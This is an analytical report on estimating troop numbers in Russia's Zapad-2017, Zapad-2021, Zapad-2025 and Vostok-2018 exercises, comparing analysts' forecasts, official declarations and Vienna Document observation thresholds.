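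Wagon orders also reflect only what the army planned months earlier. In his December review of the exercise, *What actually happened during Zapad 2017*, Kofman (2017) wrote that Russia seemed to have ordered considerably more wagons than it used. He thought the General Staff might have made plans in 2016 for a larger exercise and then reduced it. If so, some forecasters may have been right about the original plan.

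Analysts were more careful about the direction of train journeys at the next Zapad, in 2021. Rochan Consulting's *Zapad-2021 Strategic-Operational exercise* listed 335 wagons for trains leaving Belarus, with a note to double the figure to cover journeys in both directions.

### The 41,000 unannounced troops

Sutyagin based the largest part of his forecast on public statements by commanders, in a second commentary under the same main title, RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). The commander of the Airborne Troops, Andrey Serdyukov, had said that his headquarters and three divisions would take part. Sutyagin thought a reconnaissance brigade would probably join them, for a total of 19,000 to 20,000 men. The commander of the Baltic Fleet had said that all the fleet's land, air and sea forces would eventually join in, and Sutyagin counted 11,700 men in its ground units and marines in Kaliningrad. The Belarusian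 defence minister had described an exercise stretching from Belarus to the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia, so Sutyagin inferred that the two brigades of the Northern Fleet's 14th Army Corps would take part, with 9,800 men.

These three groups add up to about 41,000. Adding the 14,900 from the declared weapons and the 11,100 to 14,600 from the railway wagons gives a total of 67,000 to 70,500. Sutyagin estimated 65,000 to 70,000.

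A commander who says that three divisions will take part may mean only that each will send part of its force. For example, OSW described an exercise in the Voronezh region that August in which two whole divisions supposedly fought each other, but only 2,000 soldiers were present. In July, a regimental exercise of an airborne division near Pskov, which also included an air assault brigade, involved 2,500 soldiers.

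Before the exercise began, OSW concluded that the official figures were far closer to the truth than the alarming ones, although Russia had deliberately kept them below 13,000. It based this mainly on the limited capacity of the announced ranges, six in Belarus and three in Russia. It expected the airborne troops to send battalion tactical groups, which are single battalions reinforced with artillery and other specialists, and did not expect any mock battle between formations of more than 1,000 soldiers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017), published on the eve of the exercise, said that Russian officials and Western analysts both tend to overcount by including a unit's entire personnel when only part of it is in the field. It added that the highest Western estimates probably included up to 20,000 National Guards and territorial reservists from civil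 defence drills. It correctly expected the true number to lie between the declared figure and the Western ones.

### What analysts counted afterwards

In October, Sutyagin reduced his estimate to about 48,000 troops. About 23,000 exercised in the areas that Russia and Belarus had reserved for Zapad, and the rest elsewhere in Russia, as far away as Sakhalin in the Pacific. Kofman put the total at no more than 45,000, mainly because he left out the 3,000 troops on Sakhalin. He also quoted General Ben Hodges, who had just retired from the US Army and had given a figure of more than 40,000.

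In December, *NATO Review* still gave a total of 60,000 to 70,000 troops, with about 12,000 in Belarus and the rest in Russia. It attributed the range to foreign analysts and gave no further breakdown. The range is so close to Sutyagin's September forecast that it may repeat a number he had withdrawn two months earlier.

| Source | What the figure covers | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian briefing, in Giles | Belarus | 10,175 |
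| RUSI | areas reserved for Zapad | about 23,000 |
| Hodges, in Kofman | whole exercise | above 40,000 |
| Norberg and Simpson | whole exercise | probably at least 40,000 |
| Kofman | whole exercise without Sakhalin | at most 45,000 |
| RUSI | whole exercise | about 48,000 |
| NATO | whole exercise | 60,000–70,000 |

The four figures between 40,000 and 48,000 are not independent. All of these analysts read the same Russian announcements, and Kofman explicitly started from Sutyagin's list, although he had also followed the exercise day by day on his blog. Sutyagin's total includes the official figure of 10,200 for Belarus, because he accepted the Belarusian statement about the number of Russians there and did not try to count them himself.

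Much of Sutyagin's total of 48,000 depends on a few entries. The largest is the Russian defence ministry's figure of "up to 10,000" gunners training in four provinces of western Russia outside the announced areas. About 4,800 were warship crews, whom the Vienna Document's troop thresholds do not cover. The strengths he lists add up to about 52,000, counting the artillery at its maximum, so he must have reduced some entries to reach his total.

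### Whole divisions and single battalions

Kofman found that the airborne divisions had sent only perhaps four or five battalions. Sutyagin lists one airborne battalion group of 450 men, and five of that size would total 2,250. The forecast included 19,000 to 20,000 airborne troops, about 17,000 more. That difference is nearly the whole gap between the lower end of the forecast, 65,000, and the later count of 48,000.

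Sutyagin's own list gives a similar result for the airborne troops, and it contains the same error for other units.

| Units | In the forecast | In the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne Troops | 19,000–20,000 | about 2,900 |
| Ground units and marines in Kaliningrad | 11,700 | at most 1,600 |
| 14th Army Corps, Northern Fleet | 9,800 | about 1,600 |
| Tamanskaya Division units | 4,700 | about 1,100 |
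| Kantemirovskaya Division and others, added from the wagon count | 11,100–14,600 | parts of the division, within the official 3,100 Russians |

The 2,900 airborne troops include 750 staff at three divisional headquarters, which explains most of the difference from Kofman's battalions. One brigade from the Northern Fleet's corps sent a group of 1,500 men, and the other sent a single company.

The forecast included about 45,700 troops on Russian soil from units that Sutyagin named in advance, but only about 7,200 of them took part. His final total still reached 48,000 because he found some 30,000 troops in units he had not named, including artillery, the Northern Fleet's ships, a tank division in the Urals and the brigade on Sakhalin. The forecast total of 65,000 was therefore about a third too high, while the forecast for the named units was more than six times the actual number. Leaving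 out the other units hid most of that error.

### Counting from the ministry's own reports

Johan Norberg of the Swedish Defence Research Agency has followed Russia's strategic exercises for more than a decade. He collects what the Russian defence ministry publishes on its website about each one, such as the stated level of command and the numbers of troops, vehicles, aircraft and ships, and compares this information across years. For 2017, he and Natalie Simpson gave the official figure of 12,700 and added in a note that the real number was probably at least 40,000.

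The analysts describe the data as "often vague, sometimes inconsistent" and almost impossible to verify from independent sources. The Russian defence ministry leaves things out, and it has a motive to exaggerate Russia's strength to intimidate others. The analysts therefore describe their result as a picture of what the ministry wants outsiders to see. They also suspect that the stated numbers include, perhaps over a long period, staff and support troops who never go to a training range.

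One equipment figure given for Zapad 2017, 1,130 pieces, overstates the declared total of 880. It equals the sum of 680 armoured vehicles, 250 tanks and 200 guns, but the 680 already included the tanks.

Norberg's method is better at finding patterns than at counting a single exercise. Russia announced 155,000 troops for Vostok-2014 and 300,000 for Vostok-2018, both in the east, where the Vienna Document mostly does not apply, but between 8,000 and 12,700 for the exercises in the west and the Caucasus from 2012 to 2017. Because the armed forces stayed about the same size, Norberg and Simpson infer that a strategic exercise always involves hundreds of thousands of people. That does not fit well with their own figure of at least 40,000 for 2017. It also holds only if Russia trains on the same scale every year, but Kofman suggested that Zapad-2017 was smaller because it did not include a large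 counter-attack with reserves from central Russia. Norberg cares less about the totals, and told UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, that what mattered was what the troops were doing.

In *The Anatomy of Zapad-2017*, Daivis Petraitis (2018), an official at the Lithuanian defence ministry, objects to basing the count on a single week. He argues that Russia tests its plan for a war in the west over four to six months and hides the test among ordinary training, and that the official exercise is close to a show for visitors. OSW also estimated that all the Russian and joint training in the west since the spring might have involved up to ten times as many troops as Zapad itself, or more than 100,000. On that count, the Polish and Lithuanian forecasts would not look absurd. But it would count many soldiers more than once, and Petraitis concedes that he lacked evidence that active forces in other military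 districts belonged to the same operation.

No method of counting can remove this uncertainty because, as Giles points out, someone outside the planning committee cannot know which of the many activities under way in Russia belong to Zapad. He adds that it is tempting to include everything in the same week. Russian officials have sometimes encouraged this broad counting. General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, said after the exercise that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and that it had taken place on many ranges.

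### Satellite images and foreign visitors

Sutyagin compiled his list from official statements and other open sources. Satellite images could have corrected the worst error in his forecast during the exercise. According to OSW, the 2,500 paratroopers who trained near Pskov in July had at least 300 heavy weapons. At that ratio, 20,000 paratroopers would have about 2,400, and the 1,650 whom Sutyagin later listed at the Strugi Krasnye range in the same region would have about 200. An analyst with a clear image of the range could tell 200 from 2,400, even if trees and camouflage nets hid some of the vehicles.

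Images would help less with the other uncertainties. An analyst can count vehicles, tents and railway wagons from above, but has to infer the number of soldiers from them, so the problem of paper strength remains. Units also move between ranges during a week, so an analyst using pictures from different days may count them twice. A photograph of two battalions a hundred kilometres apart does not show whether the same headquarters is directing them.

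Belarus invited major Western media, representatives of the OSCE and the Red Cross, and military observers and attachés from many NATO and other countries to parts of the exercise. Giles judged the opportunities for studying the exercise in Belarus better than ever before. According to NATO, Russia offered military attachés a strictly controlled visitors' day near St Petersburg. The official figure for Belarus is therefore the most trustworthy of the 2017 figures, although the guests saw only portions of the activity. Belarus said that the last Russian troops had left on 28 September, but a week later NATO was still assessing whether they had.

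### What the inflated forecasts did

*The Economist* was still repeating the high forecasts on 23 September, three days after the exercise ended, when it wrote that Zapad had involved sending 100,000 troops to Belarus and the Baltic. Giles, who quotes the line, expected the number to become one of the lasting myths about Russian exercises. He also thought the alarm helped Moscow, since Russia could stay silent about the scale of the exercise and let Western media make it more intimidating.

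Ukraine may have been harmed most by its own forecast. It had good reason to worry about Russian troops north of its border, but Giles thinks its claim of 240,000 troops, and a later claim that most of the Russians had stayed in Belarus, made its officials less credible. The claims also offended Belarus, and the two countries' armed forces had tense talks that lasted into November. NATO's military preparations were much more restrained than its public statements. The alliance did not raise the readiness of its battalions in the Baltic states and Poland, and the United States sent only small temporary reinforcements.

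After forecasts of 100,000 troops, a total of 45,000 seemed small, although it was about three and a half times the declared figure. Russian commentators soon made use of the gap between the forecasts and the total.

### How much error to allow

The most reliable method was to identify units from reports published during and after the exercise and count only the part of each that had deployed. Its weakness is that some entries rest on a single official figure. Removing the 10,000 gunners lowers Sutyagin's estimate from 48,000 to 38,000, while counting every listed strength in full raises it to about 52,000. A reasonable range for the whole exercise is therefore 38,000 to 52,000 troops, and the published totals are probably close to one another because they share sources.

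The estimates are lower for the areas that Russia and Belarus had announced. The troop strengths that Sutyagin lists for the three Russian training ranges add up to about 7,100, nearly three times the declared 2,500. Adding the 10,200 in Belarus gives about 17,300. His figure of 23,000 must also include nearby sites and units, probably the Kamenka range, the Baltic Fleet and Kaliningrad's air defences. Even 17,300 is well above the Vienna Document threshold of 13,000, but whether Russia had to add the two countries' troops together is a legal question.

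The forecasts need a much wider margin of error. Matching declared weapons to units worked well for Belarus, and halving the wagon order gave a sensible upper limit on the number of Russians who could have gone there. Counting every unit that commanders mentioned at full strength gave results four to seven times too high in every case that can be checked against the later list. One exercise is too few to produce a correction factor, but it is reason enough to treat any total of this kind as an upper limit until someone has established how many battalions each division sent.

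## Why did the announced figures jump in 2021 and fall in 2025?

On 20 August 2021 Major General Yevgeny Ilyin of the Russian defence ministry announced that around 200,000 personnel would take part in Zapad-2021, scheduled for 10 to 16 September. Russia had declared 12,700 troops for the previous Zapad. In a study written in July, Norberg and Simpson had said that it would be "sensational" if Moscow announced around 100,000 to 150,000 for an exercise in the west. Russia still gave a small figure, but now published a large one as well.

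### Two sets of numbers for Zapad-2021

Two days before the exercise began, Gavrilov (2021), head of Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, gave the other OSCE states the details in *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise*. He listed up to 200,000 personnel in Russia and Belarus, about 80 aircraft, up to 15 ships and up to 760 pieces of equipment, including 290 tanks and 240 guns, mortars and rocket launchers. He also said that no more than 6,400 troops on Russian territory would fall under the Vienna Document.

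Viktor Gulevich, the chief of the Belarusian general staff, had made a similar distinction at a press conference on 5 August. According to a summary by Rochan Consulting, the analyst Konrad Muzyka's firm, Gulevich expected 12,800 troops in Belarus, 2,500 of them Russian and 50 from Kazakhstan, but said that only 6,300 came under the Vienna Document. The summary includes no reason for excluding the rest.

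| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| Russian defence ministry | Russia and Belarus | up to 200,000 |
| General Gerasimov | the Mulino range on 13 September | 20,000 |
| Belarus | everyone on Belarusian soil | 12,800 |
| Russia, after the exercise | Russian and foreign troops in Russia | at most 9,000 |
| Russia, in its formal notice | troops in the exercise | about 7,500 |
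| Russia | troops in Russia under the Vienna Document | at most 6,400 |
| Belarus | troops in Belarus under the Vienna Document | 6,300 |

The 6,400 and the 6,300 add up to 12,700, exactly the figure declared in 2017. This combined total for the two countries is below the observation threshold of 13,000. Using the 7,500 from Russia's formal notice instead of the 6,400 gives 13,800, which is above the threshold.

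The 7,500 figure comes from the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021). The extra 1,100 may be foreign contingents, since Russia later said that up to 2,000 foreign troops took part. The American delegation asked Russia how it interpreted "single operational command" and why the whole exercise was not one activity under such a command. It also pointed out that a state planning an exercise with more than 40,000 troops in 2021 should have said so by November 2019.

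On 13 October, the Russian Delegation to the OSCE's *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (2021) put the number of Russian and foreign troops in the Russian phase at no more than 9,000 and concluded that Russia had not been obliged to invite anyone. The same briefing repeated the total of 200,000 without reconciling the two figures.

Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, gave a figure that fits neither account. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* (2022), he said that 20,000 troops took part on 13 September at Mulino, a range in the Nizhny Novgorod region. The Estonian service points out that this event alone would have exceeded the observation threshold. Gerasimov's figure is also more than twice the 9,000 that Russia gave the OSCE for all its ranges together. He may have included airmen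 and support staff, or counted whole units that had sent only some of their troops. If so, he used a different counting method from the one Russia used for the OSCE.

### Guests instead of observers

Russia did not invite observers under the Vienna Document. NATO spokeswoman Oana Lungescu said the alliance had received no invitation (The Moscow Times, 2021). Russia instead invited military delegations from 12 countries and attachés from 34 to Mulino on 13 September, 134 people in all. It left out the attachés of NATO countries, explaining that NATO had not invited Russian attachés to its Defender Europe 2021 exercise.

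Under the Vienna Document, Russia could not have chosen its guests in this way or limited them to a single day. Belarus invited Lithuania, the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, the United Nations and the Red Cross, while maintaining that its official numbers required no observers. The list of invitees comes from Taranov's (2025) article on the next Zapad, *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*.

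In 2017, according to NATO, Russia declined to give notice of Zapad because it had so few troops on its own territory. For the 2021 exercise, it listed Zapad in the annual calendar on 13 November 2020 and sent the detailed notice on 30 July 2021, exactly 42 days ahead. By its own count of 6,400 troops, it did not have to give notice, although 290 tanks in a single activity would have required it.

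### What the 200,000 counted

The declared weapons are the best clue to what changed between 2017 and 2021. The declared number of people rose almost sixteenfold, from 12,700 to 200,000, while the number of armoured vehicles and guns fell from 880 to at most 760. The 2021 figures included 290 tanks, 40 more than in 2017, and 240 guns, just below the thresholds of 300 and 250. An exercise that had really grown sixteenfold would have needed many more tanks. Most likely the ministry counted weapons as before and changed only how it counted people.

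Wilk and Żochowski (2021), in *The Zapad-2021 exercises*, a commentary for the Warsaw institute OSW, noticed the same imbalance and explained it by a large share of signals, electronic warfare, engineer and supply units. Such units have few tanks, but they can hardly account for one tank per 690 people, when the ratio in 2017 was one to 51. Wilk and Żochowski also took the 290 tanks and 240 guns as Russia's alone and listed Belarus's 140 tanks and 110 guns separately, which would make 430 tanks and 350 guns, well above both thresholds. But Gavrilov, speaking five days after they published, gave his figures for the two countries together.

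Wilk and Żochowski believed that 200,000 was the true scale of Russia's recent strategic exercises, and suspected that the real operation was at least twice as large. Their main calculation was that 15 training grounds with 6,400 soldiers each could hold 96,000, but Gavrilov's statement made clear that Russia had offered 6,400 as the limit for its whole territory, not for each training ground.

Muzyka showed two ways of reaching 200,000. One would be to take every ground unit out of Russia's Western and Southern military districts, which plainly did not happen. The other is to count everyone, in uniform or not, who took part in any related drill from spring to autumn. Rochan Consulting gave several examples:

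- In August a joint group practised for a radiation accident at a naval base near Severodvinsk. Its members came from the defence ministry, the emergencies ministry, the nuclear company Rosatom, two shipyards and the local government.
- A chemical defence brigade rehearsed the response to an accident at the Kursk nuclear power plant.
- The National Guard held its own large exercise in July.

Muzyka thought that Ilyin might have been telling the truth in this sense. Michael Kofman offered much the same explanation in War on the Rocks' *Zapad-2021* (2021) but still called the number inflated, because it would include people with a very small role. The area covered by the 200,000 is also uncertain. The Jamestown Foundation's *Massive Zapad 2021 War Games Begin* (2021) reported that the figure included drills as far away as the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, on the Pacific, whereas Gavrilov named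 only nine training grounds in the Western Military District and two areas of the Baltic.

There is no reliable total for troops in the field. Muzyka expected at least 15,000 ground troops on the Russian ranges, which with those in Belarus would make about 28,000. After the exercise, Kofman (2021), in *Zapad 2021*, counted at least 15 ranges in use in Russia and six in Belarus and judged the exercise larger than that of 2017, but gave no total. The number of troops in the field that week was therefore probably above the 38,000 to 52,000 of Zapad-2017 and far below 200,000.

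Belarus's own figure was also too low, though by much less. Taranov counted 100 passenger wagons in reports of military trains from 19 July to 21 August 2021. At 50 to 72 men per wagon, they could have carried 5,000 to 7,200 Russians, two to three times the declared 2,500. These are upper limits, because some wagons may have been half empty. By late August, Muzyka had identified three Russian battalion tactical groups in Belarus. At his estimate of about 900 men each, they alone would have slightly exceeded 2,500. Even a small excess matters, because Belarus had declared 12,800 troops, and 200 more would have brought the total to the Vienna Document threshold of 13,000.

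### 300,000 troops in the east

Vostok-2018 is a comparison case because Russia had no threshold to stay under in the Far East. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, announced 300,000 troops, 36,000 vehicles, 1,000 aircraft and 80 warships, and said the exercise would surpass the Soviet Zapad-81.

Hedlund, in *Russia's ground forces*, considered about 60,000 troops more credible than Shoigu's figure, which would have meant a third of Russia's armed forces, then fewer than a million people, or nearly all of its ground forces, about 350,000. Hedlund thought the ministry had counted every participating unit at full strength. Kofman described the same method in an interview with Voice of America, reprinted as PTV News' *Analysts* (2018), and called the results "true lies". The ministry seems to have used this method deliberately, whereas Sutyagin did so by mistake in his forecast for Zapad-2017.

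Other estimates were higher than Hedlund's but still far below the official figure. Business Insider cited estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 from The Diplomat and about 150,000 from others. It added that the districts involved had perhaps 7,000 to 10,000 vehicles, and that bringing in another 25,000 would have clogged the railways and roads. According to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow’s much-ballyhooed Vostok-2018 military maneuvers involve far fewer soldiers than advertised* (2018), the Russian military journalist Alexander Golts expected fewer than half of the 300,000 to take part and noted that the Russian media had reported no call-up of reservists. The Jamestown Foundation drew a similar conclusion from Russian reports of how many troops went home afterwards. None of these estimates is based on a published list of units.

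The ministry's own briefing partly supports the doubters. It placed up to 25,000 Russian soldiers at Tsugol, the range east of Lake Baikal that hosted the main event, and its map showed the headquarters of five armies there. Norberg and Simpson doubted that these headquarters could have had all their forces in an area of 36 by 24 kilometres, and supposed that battalions stood in for regiments or brigades. They still regard 300,000 as the better guide to how large a force Russia can set in motion.

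If Hedlund is right about Vostok and the ministry counted Zapad-2021 the same way, dividing the 200,000 by five gives 40,000. That is a rough guess from a single ratio, and Kofman's impression that the exercise was larger than the 2017 one suggests a somewhat higher number.

### Small in the west, large in the east

The contrast between Zapad and Vostok is part of a wider pattern that NATO's magazine pointed out after Zapad-2017. The table below adds Zapad-2021 and the later figures from Norberg and Simpson to NATO's list.

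| Year | Exercise | Region | Troops announced by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Zapad | west | 11,920 |
| 2014 | Vostok | east | 100,000, later 155,000 |
| 2015 | Tsentr | centre | 95,000 |
| 2016 | Kavkaz | south | 12,500 |
| 2017 | Zapad | west | 12,700 |
| 2018 | Vostok | east | 300,000 |
| 2019 | Tsentr | centre | 128,000 |
| 2020 | Kavkaz | south | 79,500 |
| 2021 | Zapad | west | 200,000 |

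From 2013 to 2019 the ministry announced fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise in the west and south and at least 95,000 for every one in the centre and east. It announced fewer than 1,000 pieces of equipment for exercises in the west and south and between 7,000 and 36,000 for those in the centre and east. Norberg and Simpson point out that most of Russia's armed forces are based west of the Urals and need as much training as the rest, which makes it doubtful that Russia simply held smaller exercises near NATO.

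The pattern goes back only to 2013. Russia announced 20,000 troops for Vostok-2010 and only 12,000 for Tsentr-2011, when it had no need to play down an exercise beyond the Urals. Norberg and Simpson attribute these figures to the army reform that began in 2008, when commanders were still trying out new units and headquarters.

NATO's explanation that the Vienna Document does not cover the Central and Eastern military districts oversimplifies the Central district's position. That district reaches west of the Urals, and Tsentr-2019 also used training grounds in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which lie inside the zone of application. Russia could announce a very large total for an exercise there because only part of it counted towards the Vienna Document thresholds.

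NATO's estimates don't provide an independent check on the eastern figures either. For Vostok-2014, NATO listed an announced figure of 100,000 and an estimate of 155,000. According to Kofman, both came from the Russian defence ministry, which raised its number after the exercise. Norberg and Simpson also list 155,000 as the ministry's own figure. For Tsentr-2015, NATO estimated between 100,000 and 160,000, against an announced 95,000, and did not explain how it reached that range. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that Russia understated its exercises in the east too, which contradicts what most analysts found for Vostok-2018.

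Kavkaz-2020 broke the pattern a year before Zapad-2021. Russia announced 79,500 people for it but only 930 pieces of equipment, the same mix of a large personnel figure and a small equipment figure. Shortly before, the ministry had held a surprise readiness inspection of 160,000 troops with 26,820 pieces of equipment. Norberg and Simpson think the ministry reduced the exercise itself because of the pandemic. Most of the equipment moved in the inspection, which counted as a snap exercise and so needed no advance notice.

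### What Russia might gain

The evidence is strongest that Russia wanted to control what foreigners see. Declared figures for Zapad have repeatedly come within a few hundred troops of the observation threshold, which is hard to put down to chance. The US Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote that Russia routinely avoids the Vienna Document's requirements. NATO also quotes a Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, who told a Moscow newspaper that the ministry had understated Kavkaz-2008 to avoid inviting international observers. That exercise was in the Caucasus, however, and NATO found no general who said the same of Zapad-2017. Russia does not seem to mind foreign officers, since it showed 134 guests around Mulino, but it wanted to decide who came and for how long.

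A second suggestion is that Russia wants to keep its neighbours uncertain. NATO regards practising *maskirovka*, or military deception, as a major part of every Russian strategic exercise. The explanation is an inference from doctrine, and no order or testimony supports it. The 2021 figures fit it only loosely, because a government that wanted to hide the size of its exercise would hardly have kept mentioning 200,000. Two incompatible numbers do leave outsiders unsure, but they would do so whatever Russia's motive.

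Deterrence explains the large figure better. *ZAPAD 2021 Communication Analysis*, from the NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, observes that Russia repeatedly emphasised the figure of 200,000. Kofman reads Zapad as an attempt to persuade Washington that a war over Belarus would not be worth fighting, and notes that Moscow had complained during the previous year about American bomber flights and Western exercises near its borders. This gave Moscow a reason to show strength in 2021 that it may have felt less strongly in 2017. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman had already presented Vostok-2018 as a response to NATO's drills, according to RUSI's *Russia’s Vostok-2018 Exercise is About a Lot More Than War With NATO* (2018). Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service see the exercises as a sign of insecurity. That is compatible with deterrence,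 since an army that considers itself weaker than NATO, as Kofman says Russia's does, gains more by looking large.

If that was the aim, it partly succeeded. The Estonian service, which is not sympathetic to Moscow, gave the size of Zapad-2021 as 200,000, up from 15,000 in 2009, 75,000 in 2013 and 100,000 in 2017, and concluded that the exercises were growing steadily. But the 2017 figure is about twice what analysts counted afterwards, and the 2021 figure is Russia's own, so the series is not evidence of growth on that scale.

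Of the possible explanations, prestige at home has the least evidence. Kofman names domestic confidence in the armed forces as one purpose of Zapad, and he guesses that the ministry raised the figure for Vostok-2014 because 100,000 did not look impressive enough. Shoigu's comparison with the Soviet manoeuvres of 1981 would have appealed to Russians who remember them. But no official has given prestige as a reason, and Norberg and Simpson warn that talk of political signals soon becomes speculation unless one can establish what the sender meant and what the recipient understood.

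### Zapad-2025

The next Zapad, from 12 to 16 September 2025, took place in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, which had begun five months after Zapad-2021. According to Taranov, the Belarusian general Valery Ravenka said in October 2024 that more than 13,000 troops would take part, enough to require observers. In February 2025 Ravenka ruled out inviting observers from countries that had not hosted Belarusian ones, and named Poland, Latvia and Estonia.

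The size of the original plan is unclear. Taranov estimates 22,000 to 26,000 troops in one place, but elsewhere he implies that 90,000 to 150,000 were planned for Belarus alone. In May 2025 Belarus announced that it and Russia would reduce the exercise by almost half and move it from the west of the country, where nearly all the ranges in the Brest and Grodno regions had been earmarked, to the interior. The main events took place around Barysau, in central Belarus. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) starts from 13,000, which would leave about 7,000 after the cut. Lithuanian intelligence expected a similar number, 8,000 in Belarus, 2,000 of them Russian.

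Unusually, an outside count was lower than the declared figure of 2,000. Taranov found reports of 88 railway wagons carrying Russian forces to Belarus by 10 September, compared with 1,286 in 2021, and estimated that 350 to 500 Russian soldiers had arrived with about 100 pieces of equipment. More may have come by road or air, or in the last two days before the exercise. Separate drills of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, with 2,000 troops from five countries, ended in Belarus on 6 September, so related exercises were still being held side by side.

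Lithuanian intelligence estimated the combined Russian and Belarusian force for Zapad-2025 at 30,000 troops, including sailors and airmen. The European Leadership Network reckoned that this was less than half the size of Zapad-2021.

Belarus notified all the OSCE states and invited observers, though its numbers no longer required it to. Two American officers came, Kyiv Post (2025) reported, and an Atlantic Council analyst it quoted thought their presence helped Moscow look open. According to the European Leadership Network, Russia had stopped implementing the Vienna Document altogether after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It no longer exchanged information or accepted inspections, so by 2025 only Belarus still had a reason to consider the thresholds when setting its numbers.

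Lukashenka said that he had reduced and moved the exercise to ease tensions. Most outside analysts believe instead that the war had left Russia without troops to spare, and the evidence on size supports them. Besides the 88 wagons, there is the cancellation in 2023 of Union Shield, the exercise that alternates with Zapad. The offensive in Donetsk was also absorbing Russian forces when the two governments announced the cut. Officials had claimed restraint before. In 2021 Gavrilov told the OSCE that Russia was voluntarily moving its large exercises away from NATO, while, as the Estonian service noted, troops were training on the Polish, Lithuanian and Norwegian borders. The Belarusian defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, also worked against the stated aim of easing tensions when he announced in August 2025 that the exercise would include planning for the use of nuclear weapons.

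A shortage of Russian soldiers does not explain why Belarus moved its own battalions inland or invited Americans. Belarus has shown more interest than Russia in keeping military transparency rules alive. It still asked to inspect units in NATO countries, and had offered its neighbours mutual inspections up to 80 kilometres on either side of their borders. Poland declined because it expected anything that Belarusian inspectors learned to reach Moscow. The European Leadership Network's judgement that the two governments turned "necessity into design" seems about right, because the war limited the number of Russians and Belarus made what diplomatic use it could of a small exercise.

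## Did dividing one operation into several exercises break the Vienna Document?

Russia claimed to follow the Vienna Document until 2022 and had stopped applying it by 2025. While it claimed to comply, its critics accused it of different things. A false declaration means that more troops took part in an exercise than the state reported for it. Evasion within the text means that the state divided its activity in a way the wording allows, so that no part reached a threshold, though the reported numbers may be accurate. A breach of purpose means that neighbours faced a large force in the field without the observers the rules should have given them, whatever the wording allows. If the wording does not allow the division, the state has broken the text itself, even if all its numbers are accurate.

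Russia and Belarus could keep a troop total down by counting each country's territory or each headquarters separately, leaving out some services, or spreading the troops over time.

### Counting each country separately

Lee Litzenberger, the second-ranking American diplomat at NATO from 2014 to 2017, reports in *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017) that Belarus notified the OSCE of a combined 12,700 Belarusian and Russian troops. Russia sent no notice of its own because, according to NATO, it claimed that only 2,000 troops would take part in Zapad on its territory.

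The rule on host states does not support Russia's refusal. Paragraph 39 determines which states must give notice, while paragraph 40 requires them to count all the land forces in the same exercise activity under a single operational command and does not limit the count to one country. If Zapad-2017 was one activity, it had 12,700 troops and 250 tanks by the two governments' own figures, and either number was enough to require notice from both countries, since both hosted it. Russia could decline only if the drills on its soil were a separate exercise, but its foreign ministry had published a combined total for a single exercise named Zapad-2017.

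The missing notice did little harm because Belarus had already supplied the total. Observation was more important, and whether it was required depends on the method of counting.

| Zapad-2017 | Troops in Belarus | Troops in Russia | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 10,200 | 2,500 | 12,700 |
| Sutyagin's list, three announced Russian ranges | 10,200 | about 7,100 | about 17,300 |
| Sutyagin's list, nearby sites included | 10,200 | about 12,800 | about 23,000 |

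Even if Sutyagin is right about every unit, neither country reaches 13,000 troops on its own in any row, but their combined total passes 13,000 in both rows based on his list. So counting the troops on each side of the border separately helped Russia more in 2017 than any concealment of troops at Luga.

The same is true of the 2013 and 2021 exercises. Each time, the official figures were just under 13,000 for Belarus but about 22,000 for Russia and Belarus combined. Some of those people may not have been land troops, but the totals exceed the observation threshold by about 9,000, even if no units were concealed.

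### Counting each headquarters separately

Russia could still defend the separate counts by saying that the forces in the two countries had different commanders. The Vienna Document does not define a "single operational command", so much of the dispute depends on how broadly the phrase can be read.

Russia used the term "operational command" narrowly in 2021. Its defence ministry said that no more than 6,400 people would take part in "maneuvers under a single operational command". The U.S. Mission to the OSCE replied that this seemed at odds with the term's conventional meaning, and that the Vienna Document refers here to the "engagement" of land forces in an "exercise activity", which is broader than "maneuvers". If the term meant only the headquarters directing the troops on one training range, a state could exercise any number of soldiers without reaching the threshold by giving each range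 its own commander.

A very wide reading does not work either. Every Russian unit ultimately answers to the General Staff, so any two drills in the same week would count as one exercise, however unrelated. The reasonable meaning lies in between. A single operational command is the headquarters that directs forces in a region as parts of one operation, even if other headquarters stand between it and the troops. This fits the ordinary military use of "operational" for the level between strategy and tactics, and the notification form, on which states give the level of command that organises and directs the exercise.

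There is some evidence of such a headquarters in 2017. According to Kofman, the General Staff worked from 17 to 20 September to set up a unified battle space 600 kilometres wide under one joint command, which included units from several armies. He does not name the headquarters. The Luga range and the Barysau range in Belarus are roughly 500 kilometres apart, so a 600-kilometre front could have included both. If it did, the troops in Belarus and at Luga belonged to one activity. This would be true even though the command existed for only part of the week, because a threshold applies if the exercise reaches it "at any time".

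The Northern Fleet, by contrast, received its own joint strategic command in December 2014, equal in rank to the military districts. NATO's magazine argues that this "greatly facilitated" the division of exercises by creating an administrative divide between the major parts of Russia's western exercises. But a permanent chain of command does not establish who directed a particular exercise. NATO itself describes a strategic exercise as a test of one military district, with all the others operating in support.

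The fleet's separate command also made little difference to the troop count. Its land units on the Kola Peninsula train more than 1,000 kilometres north of Luga, outside any 600-kilometre front that includes Belarus. Sutyagin's later list includes only about 1,600 of these soldiers, and most of the fleet's other participants were sailors.

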